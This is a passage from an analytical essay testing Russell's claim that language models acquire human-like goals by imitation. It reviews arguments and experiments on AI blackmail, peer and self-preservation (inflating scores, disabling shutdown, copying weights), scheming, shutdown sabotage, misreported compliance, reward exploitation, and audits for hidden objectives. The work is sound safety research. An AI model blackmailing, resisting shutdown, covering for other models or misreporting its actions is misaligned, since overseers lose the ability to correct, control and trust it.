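The router comes closest to Russell's picture of a conversation switching modes on, but it could also serve a goal that no writer had. If a company trained a model to keep users engaged, the model might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters cared about engagement. This would be the same problem that recommender systems have, and it would not come from imitation.

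Marks and colleagues are much more hopeful than Russell about finding out which goals a model has. If they are right, dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and the model will represent those traits in the Assistant much as it does in the people described in its training text. Researchers could then use human text to learn what to look for inside the network. This challenges Russell's premise that nobody can tell which goals a model has acquired. But Marks and colleagues admit that existing tools may mostly find the representations that are easiest to understand. A goal that arose in post-training could be harder to recognise, and they expect a massive increase in post-training to create more room for such goals.

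### Goals from somewhere else

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky rejects the idea that language models imitate people, arguing that predicting text is harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict that line, a model has to work out the primes from the product, a problem so hard that some encryption depends on it. A model is also scored on predicting the exact nonsense word a person makes up, which is harder than making one up.

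An actress who plays someone perfectly has to know which mistakes that person would make, but this does not make her equally error-prone. Yudkowsky concludes that because the training task is different from being human, and harder, it would be surprising if the resulting systems thought like humans. If so, a model's human-like words are weak evidence of any goals of its own, and Russell's inference from imitation to human-like goals fails.

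Yudkowsky is right that prediction can demand more than human ability, which supports Bengio's point that imitation is not limited to human-level ability. But knowing the training task is not enough to know what training produces, as one commenter objected beneath the post. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise calls the emphasis on next-word prediction a confusion of levels. Yudkowsky's analogy also implies, though he does not say so, that an actress who plays someone accurately acts on that person's goals while she is on stage. Unless she has some reason to stop acting, the audience has to deal with the character's goals rather than hers.

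Goals learned from text might also not be human because AI systems write some of that text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a capable model has to predict the world that produces its data, not just one author at a time. That world includes other AI systems, and a model might be predicting the output of a malign one without anybody realising. Russell's second premise, that people's goals guide the words in the training text, becomes less true as AI systems write more of it.

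Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical AI that would work like the human brain, accepts Russell's central premise but finds it fairly reassuring. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he describes pre-training as a strange process with no equivalent in people. A network learns to predict the next word in a given context, and that prediction directly becomes its output. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and what queuing gets him, but joins the queue only if they already like ice cream or want to fit in. A language model copies without needing such a motive. Byrnes writes that human-like desires "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behaviour it copies.

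He finds this reassuring because people who act kindly in human writing are usually not plotting a betrayal. Pre-training therefore produces much more lasting kindness than deceptive kindness, along with a lot of grumpy or incoherent behaviour. Training on human ratings removes most of the grumpiness, but raters cannot tell the two kinds of kindness apart, so the ratio between them stays the same. Rewarding correct answers is worse, in his view, because it favours any behaviour that succeeds, including lying and cheating.

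Byrnes estimates that imitation accounts for 99% of what current models can do, and illustrates this with figures he admits are partly made up. In his example, an untrained network might answer a difficult proof question correctly with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pre-training raises this to 0.1%, training on ratings to 1%, and rewards for correct answers to 30%. Measured in bits, pre-training contributes log₂(10⁴⁷) ≈ 156 and everything afterwards log₂(300) ≈ 8, so imitation contributes about 95% of the total.

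Those figures measure competence, and the same may not hold for goals. Eight bits can single out one pattern of behaviour among about 300, so later training could determine a model's goals even if nearly all of its skill came from imitation. Byrnes does not make this point about goals, but it fits his description of post-training as favouring some learned patterns over others. His view and Russell's could then be combined, with human writing supplying the possible goals and rewards selecting among them.

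Byrnes says his rule of thumb might stop holding if reinforcement learning grows enough, and that people should then worry more. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that superintelligence will require systems that search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. He expects such systems to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. A commenter replied that humans also choose actions for their results but have social instincts that restrain them, so a model built on human imitation might keep some of that restraint. Byrnes doubts this restraint would last through long, open-ended learning.

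Byrnes and Russell disagree partly about what counts as reassuring. Byrnes is relieved when a model is no more ruthless than ordinary people, whereas Russell worries about a model having ordinary personal ambitions. Russell can also accept that rewards are dangerous, given his older critique of fixed objectives.

These positions part on four questions:

- **Does the imitated text shape a model's goals?** Russell, Bengio and colleagues and Byrnes think it does, while Shanahan and colleagues allow this only for the characters a model plays.
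- **Are those goals human-like?** Russell expects them to be, and Yudkowsky would be surprised if the system behind the words thought as humans do.
- **Does imitation or later training produce the goals that matter most?** Russell's argument stresses imitation, whereas Byrnes and Cohen and Hutter see the greater danger in reinforcement learning.
- **Can anyone inspect them?** Russell says that nobody yet can, and Marks and colleagues think that researchers may be able to if the goals belong to a human-like character.

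## What experiments show about goals in language models

### Does the training text shape what models choose?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training the same model four times and changing only the text. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the team filtered out most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The third got ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents that showed AI systems behaving badly. The fourth got the same mix, except that its machine-written documents showed AI systems behaving well.

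The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one, which serves the AI against its developers' wishes. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make it loyal to its own values. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the added documents covered similar situations. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

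| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% show no general preference for misconduct. The extra documents about bad behaviour made no difference on the textbook questions. The documents about good behaviour had a large effect on both sets of questions, and much of it remained after post-training. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on these documents made 9% misaligned choices, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after post-training,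 perhaps because misconduct was easier to train away when the model had already learned about it.

These models were small, each condition had one training run, and none of the models had the reinforcement learning on checkable answers that current models get. The questions also measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model does when it has tools.

Anthropic came to a similar view of its commercial models after studying blackmail in a staged test. In the test, the model manages a fictional company's email, and the messages reveal that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but it now thinks the behaviour came largely from pre-training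 and that post-training failed to discourage it. Safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of chat, so a model acting as an agent with tools may have reverted to the behaviour of AI systems in dramatic stories from its pre-training data.

The evidence is in a longer report by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also called *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Further training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This training used documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and stories about admirable AI systems, although the stories were not about blackmail. The gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

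Training a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted temptations very similar to those in the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained them on scenarios much like the test. Later models did not have that training, so their scores are better evidence. Anthropic has since found other failures in simulated workplaces, such as agents altering records or hiding a change to code.

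However, good stories might reduce blackmail even if rewards caused it, so their effect does not establish the cause. The reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment could not show whether rewards for mathematics or programming encourage blackmail.

Both studies give strong evidence that the text models imitate shapes what they choose. But the text that mattered was about AI, whereas Russell's argument concerns the goals people pursue when they write, which neither team varied. A closer test would, for example, train a model on text without any sales letters and check whether it still tried to sell things. A model that has learned from science fiction how a threatened AI behaves has learned to play a role, which fits the role-play account at least as well as Russell's.

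### Do models choose goals as people do?

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions needs two or four ingredients in the right order. On each of 144 turns, the player picks a potion, tries a recipe and learns whether it worked. Players aren't told which potions to pursue, and a surprise test at the end covers all six.

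People gradually learned the recipes and then tended to rehearse them in cycles. The entropy of their choices, which measures how evenly they were spread, averaged 1.67, compared with ln 6 ≈ 1.79 for someone who chose all six equally often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it, so they did better than people during the game but worse on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern, but every model, including one fine-tuned on psychology experiments (Centaur), was further from the nearest person than people typically were from each other. Telling two of the models to act like the human participants made little difference.

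This result counts against the idea that imitation reproduces human choices wholesale. It matters less for the personal ambitions Russell has in mind, because choosing a potion is closer to a habit of exploration. The study also did not test a model fresh from pre-training, so later training may have replaced habits the models once had. One would expect systems trained on rewards to repeat a known recipe to collect another success.

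Other researchers found behaviour that looks more human because it resembles loyalty to a colleague. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Kahn (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. At a fictional company, a model had to grade another model or manage the files that held the other model's parameters. Doing the job faithfully would get the other model shut down. The instructions did not mention protecting the other model.

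All eight models acted to protect another model from shutdown to some degree, by inflating scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms or copying the other model's parameters to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly and called the shutdown unethical. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when another model was present, in 31% of runs compared with 1% when it was alone.

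*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and explains self-preservation by the assigned goal, as Russell's coffee example does. That explanation fits these results badly, because protecting the other model meant failing at the task. Imitation fits better, because people often protect their colleagues and write about doing so. But Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that her team does not know the cause. Possible causes include role-play, patterns in the training data, a real motive to preserve other models, and safety training that taught too broad an idea of harm. Haiku's open refusals suggest that safety training was the cause, at least for that model. The team had not yet tested whether models would also protect a human employee from being fired, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

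Staged scenarios make all such results hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the original blackmail study, the researchers deliberately left the models no ethical way to achieve their goals, and they knew of no real cases of such behavior at the time. *SchemeArena* (2026) measured scheming, in which an agent covertly works against the people it serves. Adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in four models, though some schemed even without one. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues used more realistic settings in *Understanding when and why agents scheme* and found almost no scheming by default. According to Elstner, the one exception was Gemini 3 Pro, at 3% in one setting. Phrases written to encourage goal-directedness could raise the rates sharply, but phrases from real products rarely did. High rates in such tests mostly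 show that models pursue goals somebody has given them, whereas Russell worries about goals they may acquire by imitating humans. The peer-preservation study is more relevant to his argument because nobody gave the models the goal of preserving their peers.

Small changes in wording can help show what drives the behaviour. In one scenario from *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a Google DeepMind study, deleting a sentence about wiping the model's parameters almost eliminated self-preserving sabotage. This result alone doesn't show whether the model had a survival goal, since a system with such a goal would also have no reason to act once the threat was gone. Sabotage fell further when the researchers removed phrases that described a "powerful agentic AI" in a sandbox. This second result is more informative, because those phrases make the scenario read like a story about a rogue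 AI without changing the danger to the model.

### Survival or finishing the task

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), the independent laboratory Palisade Research gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, by Chin's account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given that instruction.

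Palisade considered that the models might be trying to complete their task, might prefer to survive, or might be imitating people or AI systems in the training text. Chin reports that Palisade also pointed to reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. Such training may reward models for getting around obstacles to a right answer, including instructions. The differences between companies fit this suggestion but don't prove it. Their models learn from broadly similar human text and go through different post-training, but the pre-training data differ too. Comparing one model before and after its reinforcement learning would be much more informative.

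Palisade tested for a survival motive by warning the models that they would never run again. Resistance to shutdown rose substantially in every model tested, although Palisade thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional. A commenter on the post rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule that gave a model points for allowing the shutdown once it had been announced. Under this rule, the warning made no appreciable difference. The commenter concluded that the models behave as though an unseen grader would mark their work.

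Russell's two accounts of self-preservation differ on whether a machine would still resist shutdown after finishing its task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a test of almost exactly this question. When told to shut down after submitting its answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the mathematics task, all three models also complied every time, even if the prompt added that the model would be wiped and replaced.

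This is good evidence against a strong survival goal in those three models, and it favours the older argument about fetching the coffee. The reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues quote from the blackmail test also favours that argument. According to that reasoning, decommissioning would end the model's ability to serve "American interests", the goal it had been given. But a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Gemini's reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, and a model's behaviour when it treats a situation as having no stakes is weak evidence of what it would do in a real one. Clear instructions don't work on every model either. Chin reports that in October 2025 Grok 4 still interfered with its shutdown about 90% of the time under Palisade's strictest wording.

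### Why an imitator is a weak restraint on rewards

As Cohen and colleagues argue, the penalty that holds a reward-trained model close to its purely predictive version may not keep it human-like.

One problem is that an agent can stay close to an imitator without behaving like the person being imitated. Suppose a careful person never takes a certain action. An imitator with limited data cannot rule out the action and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time then matches the imitator exactly and receives no penalty, even though the person would never take it.

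Their main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any theory of how people act, and construct a second theory that makes the same predictions until some new event E and afterwards predicts whatever earns the most reward. No past data can distinguish the two. An ideal Bayesian imitator, which favours theories that a short computer program can express, will therefore still give the second theory some weight. That weight is at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first, where Δ is the extra length of its program in bits:

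Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K of something is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. U is the reward function, v is the target reward, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant. After E, an agent can switch to seeking nearly maximal reward for the rest of its existence, with a total penalty of at most about Δ bits.

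If Δ were 50 bits, for example, and the designers tolerated an average deviation of 0.1 bit per action, the total over 500 actions would be enough to allow the switch. The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, but this helps extremely slowly.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists within the allowance, but it doesn't prove that training would find it, and real networks only approximate the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained an agent by reinforcement learning while penalising departures from the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent exploited the model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviours. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet build one efficiently enough to test the idea.

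Enough reward could therefore lead even a model with human-like goals to act in ways no person would. Kutasov and colleagues found that good behaviour lasted through reinforcement learning, but their rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents, so their finding does not contradict this.

### Finding one goal and finding all of them

Russell told the senators in 2023 that nobody can find out which goals a model has. Asking the model is not enough. One model in Palisade's experiments reported that it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

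Auditors have since had some success with other methods. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate the model. The researchers had first taught the model about errors in the systems that score answers during post-training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that the training had never rewarded it for exploiting, so it had learned something more general than how to exploit particular errors. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. One of their tools was the sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

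That disproves the strongest reading of Russell's claim, at least for a planted goal. But the researchers knew what they had planted, so they could tell when a team was right. Nobody knows an ordinary model's goals beforehand, so a team that finds one cannot tell how many remain. Finding every goal also becomes less likely as the number grows, and Russell suspects that a model may acquire far more than ten. If an audit had an independent three-in-four chance of finding each goal, it would find all of five goals about 24% of the time and all of ten about 6% of the time.

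*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raises the same difficulty with the question "Did our audit catch everything?" Researchers are trying to help audits catch more by using larger tests. Anthropic's *AuditBench* consists of 56 models that have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them and were all trained not to confess when asked. Some of the behaviours appear only in particular contexts, as Russell's goal-seeking modes would. Anthropic also has a method that turns a network's internal states into readable text, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the company has used it in pre-release audits of models including Claude Mythos Preview. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.
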